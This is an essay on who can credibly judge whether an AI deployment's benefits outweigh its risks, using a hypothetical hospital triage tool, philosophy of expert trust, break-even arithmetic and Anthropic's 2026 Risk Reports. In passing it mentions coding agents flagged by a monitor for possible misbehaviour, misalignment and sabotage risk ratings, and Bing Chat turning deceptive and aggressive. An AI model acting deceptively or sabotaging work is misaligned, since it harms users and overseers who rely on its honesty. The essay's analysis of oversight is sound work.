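# Who can credibly judge whether an AI deployment's benefits outweigh its risks

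## The decision, and what makes a judge of it credible

A benefit-risk determination is a decision, with reasons, about whether the expected benefits of a particular deployment of a technology justify its risks. Regulators of medicines and medical devices make such decisions routinely. Similar decisions now arise for AI systems, and the AI company Anthropic publishes determinations about its own models.

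In each of these decisions, the deployer is the company or agency that wants to put the system into use and holds most of the evidence about it. The overseer is anyone who must approve, refuse or review the deployment without having produced that evidence, such as a government agency, an outside auditor or a hospital board.

Nearly everything the overseer knows about the system therefore comes from the party seeking approval. Medical device reviewers acknowledge that they need manufacturers to tell them about gaps in the data because they can't find them unaided. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported one reviewer's advice to manufacturers: "Be honest with us. We know that gaps will exist in your data." The reviewer, Holborow, spoke for a notified body, an organisation that European governments designate to certify devices.

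### A triage tool for a hospital network

A hypothetical hospital network is considering an AI triage tool that ranks patients arriving at its emergency departments by how urgently they need care. The departments receive 100,000 visits a year. The vendor says the tool will prevent 40 deaths a year and cause 10. For example, it might save a patient whose heart attack a tired nurse would have missed, but cause another patient's death by ranking a blood infection too low. The vendor holds nearly all the test data.

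The vendor is the deployer here and the network is the overseer, even though the network's own staff will use the tool. If the vendor's figures are right, the tool prevents one death in every 2,500 visits and causes one in every 10,000, for a net reduction of 30 deaths a year. The network cannot confirm either figure by observing its own wards, where a patient the tool saved looks like any other patient who goes home.

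Software for diagnosis or prognosis counts as a medical device in Europe, so a tool like this would probably come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). The regulation defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A benefit-risk determination covers every assessment of benefit and risk that may be relevant to using the device for its intended purpose. But the manufacturer states that purpose, on the label, in the instructions and in sales material. If the vendor describes its tool as one for adults and a busy department uses it on children anyway, any deaths among those children fall outside the definition. So the deployer helps frame the question as well as supply the evidence.

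### One case or a general rule

A determination settles one case, while a general rule, such as a fixed safety threshold, settles a whole class of cases in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples of such thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

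Neither limit accounts for benefits. Suppose a regulator refused any hospital triage tool that caused more than 5 deaths per 100,000 visits. That rule would exclude the vendor's tool, which by the vendor's figures saves a net 30 lives a year, but allow one that caused 4 deaths per 100,000 visits and prevented only 1.

Rules still have an advantage, because someone other than the applicant can set them. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator, rather than individual companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems mostly use a different kind of threshold, a level of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards. But ability is only a proxy for harm, and it leaves out factors such as who is likely to misuse the model.

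Applying a rule also requires a judge. Someone must establish that the triage tool causes 10 deaths and not 4, and the vendor holds the data for that. When a British nuclear plant's risk falls between the two figures, which are a factor of a hundred apart, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and what is practicable depends on the plant. For a determination, the judge must also estimate the benefits and decide whether they are worth the harm. According to EUPATI's *Benefit-risk evaluation at the time of approval*, training material for patients, European legislation and guidance on medicines are less concrete about weighing benefits and risks than about other parts of the evaluation. Europe does require a public assessment report for every application, whether it succeeds or fails, showing how the European Medicines Agency assessed the medicine.

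### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) implies that the network can reasonably believe a figure it has no means of checking. Suppose person A has evidence for a claim p, for instance that the tool will prevent 40 deaths and cause 10. Person B has no evidence for p, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe p too, even if B has not carried out the inquiry, is not competent to do so, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps would not understand it.

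Hardwig's main argument is that it would be absurd to call believing without evidence always irrational. People in any complex society believe a great deal that they could never verify, so on that view, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment in which teams went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events of interest. The article had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was produced.

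But B's reasons are about A, and Hardwig denies that they are evidence for p. The case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence, and a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has examined the evidence. Hardwig grants that whether a reliable expert's word is itself evidence depends on how one understands "evidence", but insists that B's reasons depend on A's either way. Suppose a consultant relied on the vendor's summary, the network's board relies on the consultant, and the health ministry relies on the board. Three parties now endorse the 40 and the 10, but there is still only one body of evidence, on the vendor's computers.

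Hardwig thought that learning enough to judge for oneself, as the board might try to do, was a romantic ideal. A capable person can avoid depending on a particular expert, but anyone who tried to avoid depending on all experts would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Consulting a second expert about the first only adds another expert to depend on. The rational layperson should therefore usually defer to experts, and should suspend judgement if possible when the best experts disagree. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, later proposed tests for choosing between disagreeing experts.

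Hardwig allows one large exception. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter more when a layperson raises them than when a fellow expert does, because fellow experts can test the argument itself and will discover the bias.

The vendor fits the exception almost by definition, since it gains from approval. Hardwig's argument thus gives the network good reason to depend on somebody, but also to hesitate if that is the vendor. The vendor's interest weakens the network's grounds for believing the 40 and the 10, but the argument gives no reason to think those figures are false. It also follows that the less an overseer can check, the more it should worry about the deployer's interest.

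### What the trust rests on

*Trust in Science* (Rolin, 2020) gives two answers to the question of what B should look for when B has to rely on A. The first, from a later paper by Hardwig (1991), is good character. A reliable informant is honest, competent in the subject, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. The second is incentives. B doesn't need to know anything about A's character if misconduct is likely to be discovered and the penalty is heavy enough that honesty is in A's own interest.

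The second answer appeals to overseers because a hospital board can assess a contract more easily than a vendor's character. But Rolin reports objections from Karen Frost-Arnold, who points out that it assumes reliable detection and effective punishment, which science lacks. Journal reviewers do not audit every stage of a study, and universities and editors can discipline people only locally. Heavy monitoring may also backfire, since some people who feel distrusted stop trying to deserve trust. Detection would be hard with the triage tool, because a patient who dies after the software ranked them too low looks much like any other patient who dies in an emergency department. Rolin thinks evidence about character and evidence about institutions supplement each other, which seems right, and Hardwig also thought that no institution could do without honest people.

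Rolin takes a further difficulty from Torsten Wilholt. Nobody accepts a claim with complete certainty, so anyone who accepts one has decided, at least implicitly, which mistake would be worse. The vendor's scientists might settle on the figure of 10 deaths based on evidence that a patient would consider insufficient. Even if they were honest and excellent scientists, their employer's position could have influenced when they stopped looking for evidence.

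### Four conditions of credibility

For someone who has to judge a deployment, these arguments come down to four conditions.

The judge needs access to the relevant information, including results the deployer would rather leave out. Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has looked at the evidence, and a judge without access would have to rely on someone else's account of it.

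The judge also needs the competence to interpret the evidence. Rolin uses Susann Wagenknecht's distinction between opaque dependence, where someone lacks the expertise to analyse another person's evidence, and translucent dependence, where they have the expertise but took no part in gathering or analysing it. Hiring a good statistician would move the network from opaque to translucent dependence. The network would ask better questions, but it would still depend on the vendor to send the data.

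The third condition is that the judge has no stake in the answer, and the fourth is that the judge is answerable for mistakes. These conditions are compatible, even though an answerable judge stands to lose something by being wrong. A judge has a stake if one answer benefits her more than the other regardless of which is true, whereas she is answerable if she suffers for a wrong answer, whichever answer that is. In practice, judges are often answerable for only one kind of mistake. If the network's medical director will lose her job over a death that the tool causes, but will hear nothing about deaths that it would have prevented, she is answerable for wrongly approving the tool but not for wrongly refusing it, which gives her a stake in refusing.

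In the hospital case, no candidate meets all four conditions. The vendor has by far the best access and probably the most competence, but also the largest stake. It is answerable through its contract and the courts, but only for harm that someone can trace to the tool. The network's board answers to patients and funders, but it sees little of the data, may not be able to interpret what it sees, and has its own stake if the tool would cut staff costs. A university statistician with no ties to either side is competent and neutral, but she has no data and faces few consequences if she is wrong.

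Meeting one condition for credibility can undermine another. The vendor could let the statistician see everything under a confidentiality agreement, but then she wouldn't be free to show the evidence for her conclusion. If the vendor paid for the months of work that a proper review takes, it would become her client. Ziosi and colleagues' list of unsolved problems in AI risk management includes both how to give outside assessors deep enough access while protecting trade secrets and how to support independent assessment without making the assessors dependent.

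### Being right and being credible

Suppose the vendor's figures are correct. If the vendor alone decided, it would approve the tool and be right. An official who approved every application without reading it would also be right. But neither approval would give an outsider any reason to believe the tool saves lives, because the vendor and the official would have approved a bad tool too.

A judge is credible when outsiders have good reason to believe the judge's conclusion, so a credible judge can also be wrong. Hardwig concedes that someone can have good reasons to believe a false claim, since even the best experts of the day may be mistaken. A panel that met all four conditions might wrongly reject the triage tool because the test sample happened to contain an unlucky run of cases.

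Financial regulation has turned the distinction into a legal test. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on the independence of auditors, the accountants who check a company's books. The rule treats independence as an objective, unbiased state of mind. Because other people can generally assess a state of mind only through external facts, the rule has two parts. An auditor is not independent if biased in fact, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would judge the auditor incapable of impartiality. A fair-minded accountant can fail the second part, and the audit then does not count as independent, however accurate it is. In an SEC staff statement (2021), Paul Munter, then acting chief accountant, called an auditor's independence "in both fact and appearance" foundational to credibility.

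A judge's credibility here depends on how the judge appears to an informed observer, which is different from popularity. Rolin uses "credibility" more loosely, to mean perceived trustworthiness, and warns that people may disbelieve a reliable speaker out of prejudice or believe an unreliable one because of a title. Watson, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, criticises fellow philosophers for inferring that the public ought to trust someone as an expert because it does. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, puts "trustworthiness before trust", treating trustworthiness as the thing to judge and trust as the response. If the network appointed a much-loved surgeon to chair its review, and the surgeon never saw the test data, staff might well accept the verdict, but the appointment would give them no better grounds for doing so.

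Credibility matters even when the deployer is telling the truth. If the vendor's figures are correct but the board turns the tool down because it has no one it can reasonably believe, about 30 more people will die each year than with the tool.

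## How benefits and risks are weighed against each other

A judge who has the figures, and good reason to believe them, still has to turn them into a decision. The usual way is to multiply the size of each possible benefit by its probability, do the same for each possible harm, and subtract the harms from the benefits. The result is the expected net benefit:

*expected net benefit = (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …) − (q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …)*

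Each *b* is a benefit and *p* its probability, and each *h* is a harm and *q* its probability.

The triage vendor's figures are already yearly averages, so the hospital network can simply subtract the 10 deaths the tool is said to cause from the 40 it is said to prevent, which gives a net gain of 30 lives a year. But suppose the tool prevents half as many deaths as the vendor claims and causes twice as many. It then prevents 20 deaths and causes 20, for no net benefit. Either error alone would still leave a net gain of 10 lives a year if the benefit were halved, or 20 if the harm were doubled. Together they cancel the gain because the claimed benefit is four times the claimed harm, and two errors of a factor of two multiply to four. Dividing the claimed benefit by the claimed harm quickly shows how much combined error would cancel a proposal's net benefit.

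The example is easy because both the benefits and the risks are counted in lives. A general-purpose AI model might save programmers time, tutor students and help someone build a weapon, and a judge can't weigh the hours saved against the deaths without deciding how many hours a life is worth. US government agencies have typically valued preventing one death at more than $10 million when assessing regulations. Any decision to approve or refuse the AI model's deployment also implies a price on a life, though many people dislike setting one.

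### The break-even probability

Much of the argument about the most capable AI systems concerns catastrophes that have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases. It helps to ask instead how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the deployment to do more harm than good.

Let *B* be the yearly benefit of the deployment after subtracting its ordinary harms, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *p* the yearly probability that the deployment brings it about. The deployment is worth having if *B* is greater than *pL*. The break-even probability is therefore

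*p\* = B / L*

Take a benefit of $10 billion a year and a loss of $10 trillion, which is about a million deaths at $10 million each. Then *p\** is 0.001, or 0.1% a year. (If the catastrophe would also wipe out that year's benefit, the exact formula is *B*/(*B* + *L*), which gives 0.0999%.)

The judge no longer needs to know *p* exactly, only whether it is above or below 0.1%. If the deployer just calls the risk "low", the judge still can't tell, because plenty of people would use that word for either 0.02% or 0.5% a year. At 0.02%, the expected loss is $2 billion and society gains $8 billion. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and society is $40 billion worse off.

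Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first in a series the company intends to publish every three to six months. In the report's summary, the company rates catastrophic risks in words, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", without giving probabilities. Anthropic says in a footnote that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages when choosing which threats to study.

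According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report broke down the threat of a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19 into steps. The company put the chance that a given group would make a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. It treated 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, as a high estimate, and cited others as low as 1 in 20,000. Anthropic rated the threat "low", but Mowshowitz thought even the 0.2% estimate was too low.

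In the example above, 0.2% a year is twice the break-even probability, while 1 in 20,000 is well below it. Neither figure can be used directly in the formula, because *p* has to be the increase in probability caused by the deployment, and the loss from such a weapon could far exceed $10 trillion. But a single word that covers so wide a range doesn't settle whether to deploy.

### What the sum is compared with

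Every benefit or harm of a deployment is a difference from a baseline, which is what would happen without it. The vendor's figure of 30 lives saved is based on the assumption that, without the tool, the network would keep relying on its current, tired nurses. If the network could save 25 lives by spending the same money on extra night staff, the tool would save only 5 more.

The alternatives include other versions of the same deployment. Suppose a rule allowing nurses to overrule the software would reduce the deaths the software prevents from 40 to 38 and the deaths it causes from 10 to 4. The net gain would rise from 30 lives to 34. The original tool is better than doing nothing, but the network should still refuse it in that form. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly thinks it was a mistake to ask whether the benefits of AI in general were worth the risks as though the risks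 were fixed, since they depend on what builders and governments do (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). That is a good reason to compare several ways of deploying a system, but someone still has to ask whether the best of them is good enough.

The choice of baseline matters most when other companies sell similar systems. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what other available systems already impose, while absolute risk is the total risk. Suppose five companies offer models that would be equally useful to a terrorist group, and that with these models on the market the yearly probability of an attack is 1%. The group needs only one model, so if one company withdraws, the group uses another and the probability stays at 1%. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero. But if an attack would cause a loss of $10 trillion, the five together impose an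 expected loss of $100 billion a year. If each provides $10 billion in benefits over the same year, the total benefit is $50 billion, half the expected loss.

There is still a serious argument for marginal reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but Anthropic dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It describes this as a collective action problem, and the five companies above face one. No company can fix the total risk by withdrawing, so somebody has to assess it.

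A deployer that counts only its marginal risk also has to count only its marginal benefit, because otherwise it measures the two against different baselines. If customers would switch to a rival's model without the deployment, most of the $10 billion benefit isn't marginal.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models can help competitors build powerful systems faster, because competitors may train on the models' outputs, learn from how they work, or attract investment once Anthropic has shown that such products sell. The company isn't sure whether faster development makes the world more or less dangerous, since it leaves less time for safety research but may help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. If a deployment does speed up less careful rivals, a calculation that assumes their models stay the same will understate the deployment's marginal risk.

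### Who gains, who loses and what cannot be undone

The sum treats the 40 patients saved and the 10 killed as interchangeable. The network might judge the result differently if most of the 10 were elderly people whose symptoms the software had learned to read poorly. Economists who defend adding up everyone's gains and losses often rely on a test Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay, and nobody can compensate the dead. With AI, the winners and losers can be entirely separate groups. A company's customers and shareholders get most of the measurable benefit, while the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack may never have used the product. A single total hides this, so a judge who thinks it matters has to ask for the gains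 and losses of each group.

Permanent losses also need separate treatment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. They showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count an extra cost against developing it now, because development removes the chance to decide later with better information. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

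When adopting a tool can't be undone, testing it first can be much better than adopting it immediately. Suppose that adopting the triage tool means dissolving a team of specialist nurses whom the network could never rehire. The tool is equally likely to save a net 30 lives a year or to cause a net 20 deaths, so on average it saves 5 lives a year, or 50 over ten years. Suppose the network instead runs the software silently for a year, with the nurses still in charge, and compares its rankings with what happened to the patients. If the network learns from this whether the tool would save lives, it can adopt the tool only if it would. It then has a half chance of saving 30 lives a year for nine years, an average of 135 lives. Waiting therefore saves 85 more lives on average than adopting immediately, even though adopting immediately has a positive expected net benefit.

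All of that advantage comes from what the network learns during the silent year. If it would learn nothing, waiting would only lead to 5 deaths. The same distinction applies to AI models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, while a company that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can never recall the copies.

### Deciding how much evidence is enough

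Someone also has to decide when the evidence for a figure is good enough to use. Wilholt's point about the vendor's scientists was that accepting a claim means deciding which mistake would be worse. This is part of an older line of reasoning that philosophers call the argument from inductive risk.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be before a scientist accepts a hypothesis. For example, people should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded that value judgments are part of the scientist's job.

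Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake may be trivial in one and disastrous in another, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. On this view, the vendor's scientists would report that the tool has, say, a 70% chance of causing no more than 10 deaths a year, and the network's board would decide whether 70% was enough.

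This division of labour is attractive, and the break-even test depends on it. The expert supplies *p*, and somebody answerable to the public supplies *B* and *L*. A deployer that reports only that a risk is "acceptably low" has made both judgments itself, and outsiders can't separate them.

But it is hard to keep values out of the probability itself. Rudner had anticipated the reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gave this objection more substance by looking at choices that scientists make long before they calculate anything. For example, in research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours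 tends to exaggerate the danger, and leaving them out tends to miss it.

Some of the triage tool's cases are borderline, like the slides. A woman with a blood infection waits 40 minutes because the software ranked her too low, and she dies, but she might have died anyway. The vendor's reviewers may attribute 6 deaths a year to the tool if they count only the clear cases, and 15 if they count every possible case. A board that receives only the figure of 10, however carefully expressed as a probability, can't tell which rule they used. Jeffrey's advice still seems right for the final step. For the earlier steps, the best the experts can do is publish their counting rule and show how the answer changes under a different one.

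### The FDA's framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has a standard way of setting out these choices. It describes the method in its guidance *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Reviewers fill in a table with four rows. For each row they write down the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then explain in prose how they weighed the whole. The rows transfer easily to the triage tool:

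| Row in the FDA's table | What reviewers consider for a drug | What the network would consider |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is and whom it affects | How many patients die because staff misjudge how urgent their cases are |
| Current treatment options | What other treatments achieve | Present staff, extra nurses and rival software |
| Benefit | What the trials showed, and how much it matters to patients | The 40 deaths prevented, and whether the test hospitals resembled this one |
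| Risk and risk management | Side effects, and measures to limit them | The 10 deaths caused, the rule for counting them, and the nurses' power to overrule |

Reviewers must name a baseline to fill in the row on current options. The separate columns keep the evidence apart from the judgement that it is good enough. This is roughly the separation Jeffrey wanted, though Douglas's borderline cases can still go unnoticed in the evidence column.

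The FDA's framework has no formula for combining the rows. Two reviewers could fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions, but a reader could find the row where they disagreed. The framework is less helpful for judging who gains and who loses, because the same patients usually receive both a drug's benefits and its side effects. For an AI system that could harm people who never use it, a fifth row showing who benefits and who bears the risks would be worth adding.

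### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to explaining, in every Risk Report, whether and why the benefits justify the risks it has identified. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. Afterwards they send their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

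If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This extra check is sensible because each of five companies could easily pass a marginal risk test that their combined risk would fail. But the policy names nobody else to judge whether marginal risk played a major role, so presumably the two executives make that judgment about their own argument.

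Measured against the four conditions of credibility, these executives have excellent access and plenty of expert help. They also run the company that gains if they decide the benefits outweigh the risks. The Trust has less of a stake, but it usually learns of the decision after they have made it.

A single determination can also cover several deployments. Under the policy, Anthropic commits to assessing each model that a report covers, but expects to analyse similar models together. In February it gave one verdict on all its development and deployment to date, including models that customers had been using for months. A hospital that judged all its software together could correctly conclude that the software did more good than harm, even if one program was killing patients.

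### The February determination

Anthropic's February report has 74 pages on risks and about four on benefits. The risk pages cover four threats: sabotage by AI models, rapid automation of research, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and new kinds of these weapons. They include test results, descriptions of safeguards and admissions of weakness. For example, the company reports that an automated monitor flags around 10,000 actions a week by its coding agents as possible misbehaviour, and that a second program filters out common false alarms.

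In the benefits section, Anthropic argues that staying among the leading AI companies lets it put extra effort into beneficial uses such as healthcare and education, develop safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. As examples of each, it says that nonprofits get discounts of 70–75%, that more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to research tools in the previous 28 days, that its research methods are "now widely used", and that it had supported a California law on AI safety.

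These are activities and counts of users. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many diseases the scientists will cure sooner, or how many of them would have done as well with another company's model. It gives no total or range for the benefits, in money or in lives, so readers have no starting point for estimating *B*.

Anthropic says it counts only its "differential impacts", beyond those of the industry as a whole. This is a better baseline than one might expect, because it doesn't set the whole value of AI against the company's own marginal risk. Some of the listed benefits are still odd. Anthropic includes its publications about the dangerous capabilities of its own models, which nobody would need if those models didn't exist. The publications do help people prepare for similar models from other companies, and only that benefit should count.

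Anthropic weighs the benefits against the risks in two sentences. In the first, it says it believes the risks are low for each of the four threats, though it adds that the effect of speeding up other developers is difficult to analyse. In the second, it says that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to carry out "potentially beneficial activities". It does not say how large the benefits are or how high the risks would have to be for the test to fail.

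### The August determination

By August the risk ratings had moved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone, the threat that the February report called sabotage. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the new ratings:

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
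| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Three of the four ratings rose between the reports. Anthropic had also narrowed its definition of the threshold for new weapons in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga reported that Anthropic said its models still passed the "societal cost-benefit test", but acknowledged that this could change as they became more capable.

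More of the listed benefits concerned policy and the company's own restraint. According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic cited its delayed and restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also cited its support for AI safety laws, its publications about risk, and its work on how AI affects jobs. Thezvi thought several of these had real merit and could see both sides of the argument, but wrote of the company's verdict, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this."

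Whether Anthropic's restraint in releasing Mythos Preview counts as a benefit depends on the baseline. It was a benefit compared with a company releasing the model to everybody at once, but if the baseline is a world in which nobody had built the model, Anthropic limited a danger it had created. Readers can't tell how much the delayed release adds to the total benefit without knowing which baseline the company is using.

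Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gives more concrete evidence in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). She writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, where it used to take up to a day, and that people defending computer systems have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The Ebola example has a baseline, unlike the security example. But a faster situation report saves lives only if somebody acts on it sooner, and finding a flaw prevents harm only if somebody repairs it before an attacker finds it. The Public Benefit Report is also separate from the document in which Anthropic weighs its benefits against its risks.

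### Whether the benefits can wait

In February, Anthropic explained its short benefits case by saying that current risks were low, and that the benefits section "may become more load-bearing" if they rose. Its policy similarly requires a specific analysis of benefits only if Anthropic finds the risk from the industry as a whole to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

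The logic is sound if the risks are low enough. With a possible loss of $10 trillion and a probability of at most 0.001% a year, the expected loss is at most $100 million a year. A large AI company could show briefly that its benefits exceed that, and another 70 pages would add little. It also makes sense to spend most of the effort on the risks, where a mistake would be worst, and a long chapter on benefits could easily turn into advertising.

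But "low" has to mean low compared with *B*/*L*, and the company gives neither number. This matters more if the risk assessment might be wrong. Suppose Anthropic's argument implies a probability of 0.01% a year, and there is a one in ten chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 1%. The probability to use is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the company's figure and just above the break-even point of 0.1%. The decision would depend on the estimate of the benefits, even though the company's best estimate of the risk was still very low.

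METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February finding of very low risk from automated research. In August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk mainly because it had become less certain, though it said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low". By Anthropic's own reasoning, the benefits case should have carried more weight at that point.

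Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to provide substantial evidence that a new drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe, before they can sell it. The FDA will therefore refuse a harmless pill that does nothing. Anthropic could fairly answer that most products don't face such a rule, because customers can judge for themselves whether software is useful. That is true of customers, but the people who would bear the catastrophic risks haven't bought anything, and they have no comparable way to show whether they think the benefits are worth the risks.

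Outside scrutiny has also focused on risk. METR's February and August reviews each dealt with a section on risk. The August review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the argument about misalignment under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. The policy's questions for external reviewers cover the information, the reasoning, disagreements, redactions and ways to reduce risk, but none is specifically about benefits.

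Anthropic could defend its brevity much more easily if it added a few lines of arithmetic that gave a cautious minimum for the yearly benefit, a maximum probability for each catastrophe, and an estimate of the loss. Outsiders would dispute all three figures, but they could also see how much each would have to change to alter the conclusion, as the hospital board can with the vendor's figures of 40 and 10.

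## What can be inferred from evidence the deployer selects

Even a complete set of figures would come from tests that the deployer chose to run and results that it chose to show. But if an overseer can check every result it sees and assumes the worst about anything missing, the deployer ends up showing everything. The economists Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave essentially the same argument for this.

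In Milgrom's version, somebody with a stake in a decision chooses what data to show the person making it, as a salesman might with a customer or a company with its regulator. The interested party can withhold any of the data but can't falsify it, perhaps because the law punishes false advertising.

### Why a deployer might reveal everything

Suppose the triage tool saves a net 30, 20, 10 or 0 lives a year, and the hospital network thinks these four numbers are equally likely. The vendor has a test result that proves which number is correct. The network will pay more for the tool if it expects the tool to save more lives.

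If vendors of all four grades kept quiet, the network would expect each tool to save 15 lives, the average across the grades. A vendor whose tool saves 30 or 20 could get a better price by showing its result, so it would. Only the two lower grades would then be silent, and the network would expect 5 lives from a silent vendor. A vendor whose tool saves 10 would therefore show its result too. Only the worst vendor would have nothing to gain from showing its result, and the network would correctly take silence to mean 0. Economists call this process unravelling.

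Milgrom's proof works for any number of grades. A vendor can always keep the network from underestimating its tool by showing everything. A network that understands how vendors behave is also right on average, so it could overestimate some tools only if it underestimated others. It therefore judges every tool correctly.

The same suspicion applies to vague claims. If the vendor says its tool saves "at least 10 lives", the network should assume 10, because the vendor would have given a higher number if it could prove one.

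The network learns the truth even though the vendor is biased, so a deployer's stake need not make its evidence uninformative. But Milgrom points out that the argument relies on an extreme kind of verification, in which the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that others study the case where the buyer can't verify how many results the seller has.

### When the overseer cannot tell whether a test exists

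Dye studied a problem of this kind in 1985. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) describe it in *Random Disclosure Costs*, some people have no information and can't prove it, so a person with bad news can pretend to be one of them.

Suppose half of all vendors have never tested their tools. A silent vendor may be one of these, whose tools save 15 lives on average, or may be hiding a poor result. The network therefore ends up expecting a silent vendor's tool to save about 11.7 lives. A vendor with a result of 20 still shows it, but vendors with results of 10 or 0 now prefer to keep quiet, so the network expects even the worst tool to save nearly 12 lives. Vendors who really have no results are worse off, because the network expects less of their tools than the 15 lives they save on average.

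A vendor can hide more when untested tools are more common. If only a tenth of vendors lacked results, the network would expect about 4.6 lives from a vendor that reported no result, and only a vendor with a result of 0 would gain by hiding it. An overseer can therefore learn more by requiring every applicant to run a particular test, even before it sees any results.

Outsiders often can't tell what an AI developer has tested or investigated. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, an AI assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes became deceptive and aggressive, but according to the paper, Microsoft never published a report on what had happened. Without one, readers can't tell whether the company found the cause and disliked it or never found it.

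*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers disclose whether and how they have stress-tested the safeguards on models they use internally. It also warns that developers may be reluctant to share results that suggest the safeguards are inadequate. Disclosing whether a test was run is useful even if the developer doesn't say how, because outsiders then know that a result exists and the developer can't hide a bad one by implying that it never ran the test.

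A company might announce only that a review took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists this as one of four possible levels of public reporting on reviews inside AI companies, between publishing nothing and publishing a summary or a detailed report. The paper notes that the public learns nothing from it about what the evaluators found. Readers should be suspicious if the company could have published the findings and didn't, but they can infer nothing from the silence if the contract kept all findings, good or bad, confidential from the start.

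### When disclosure is costly

A deployer may also have a good reason to withhold a favourable result, because publishing it could help competitors or require expensive verification. Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983, using a fixed cost of disclosure.

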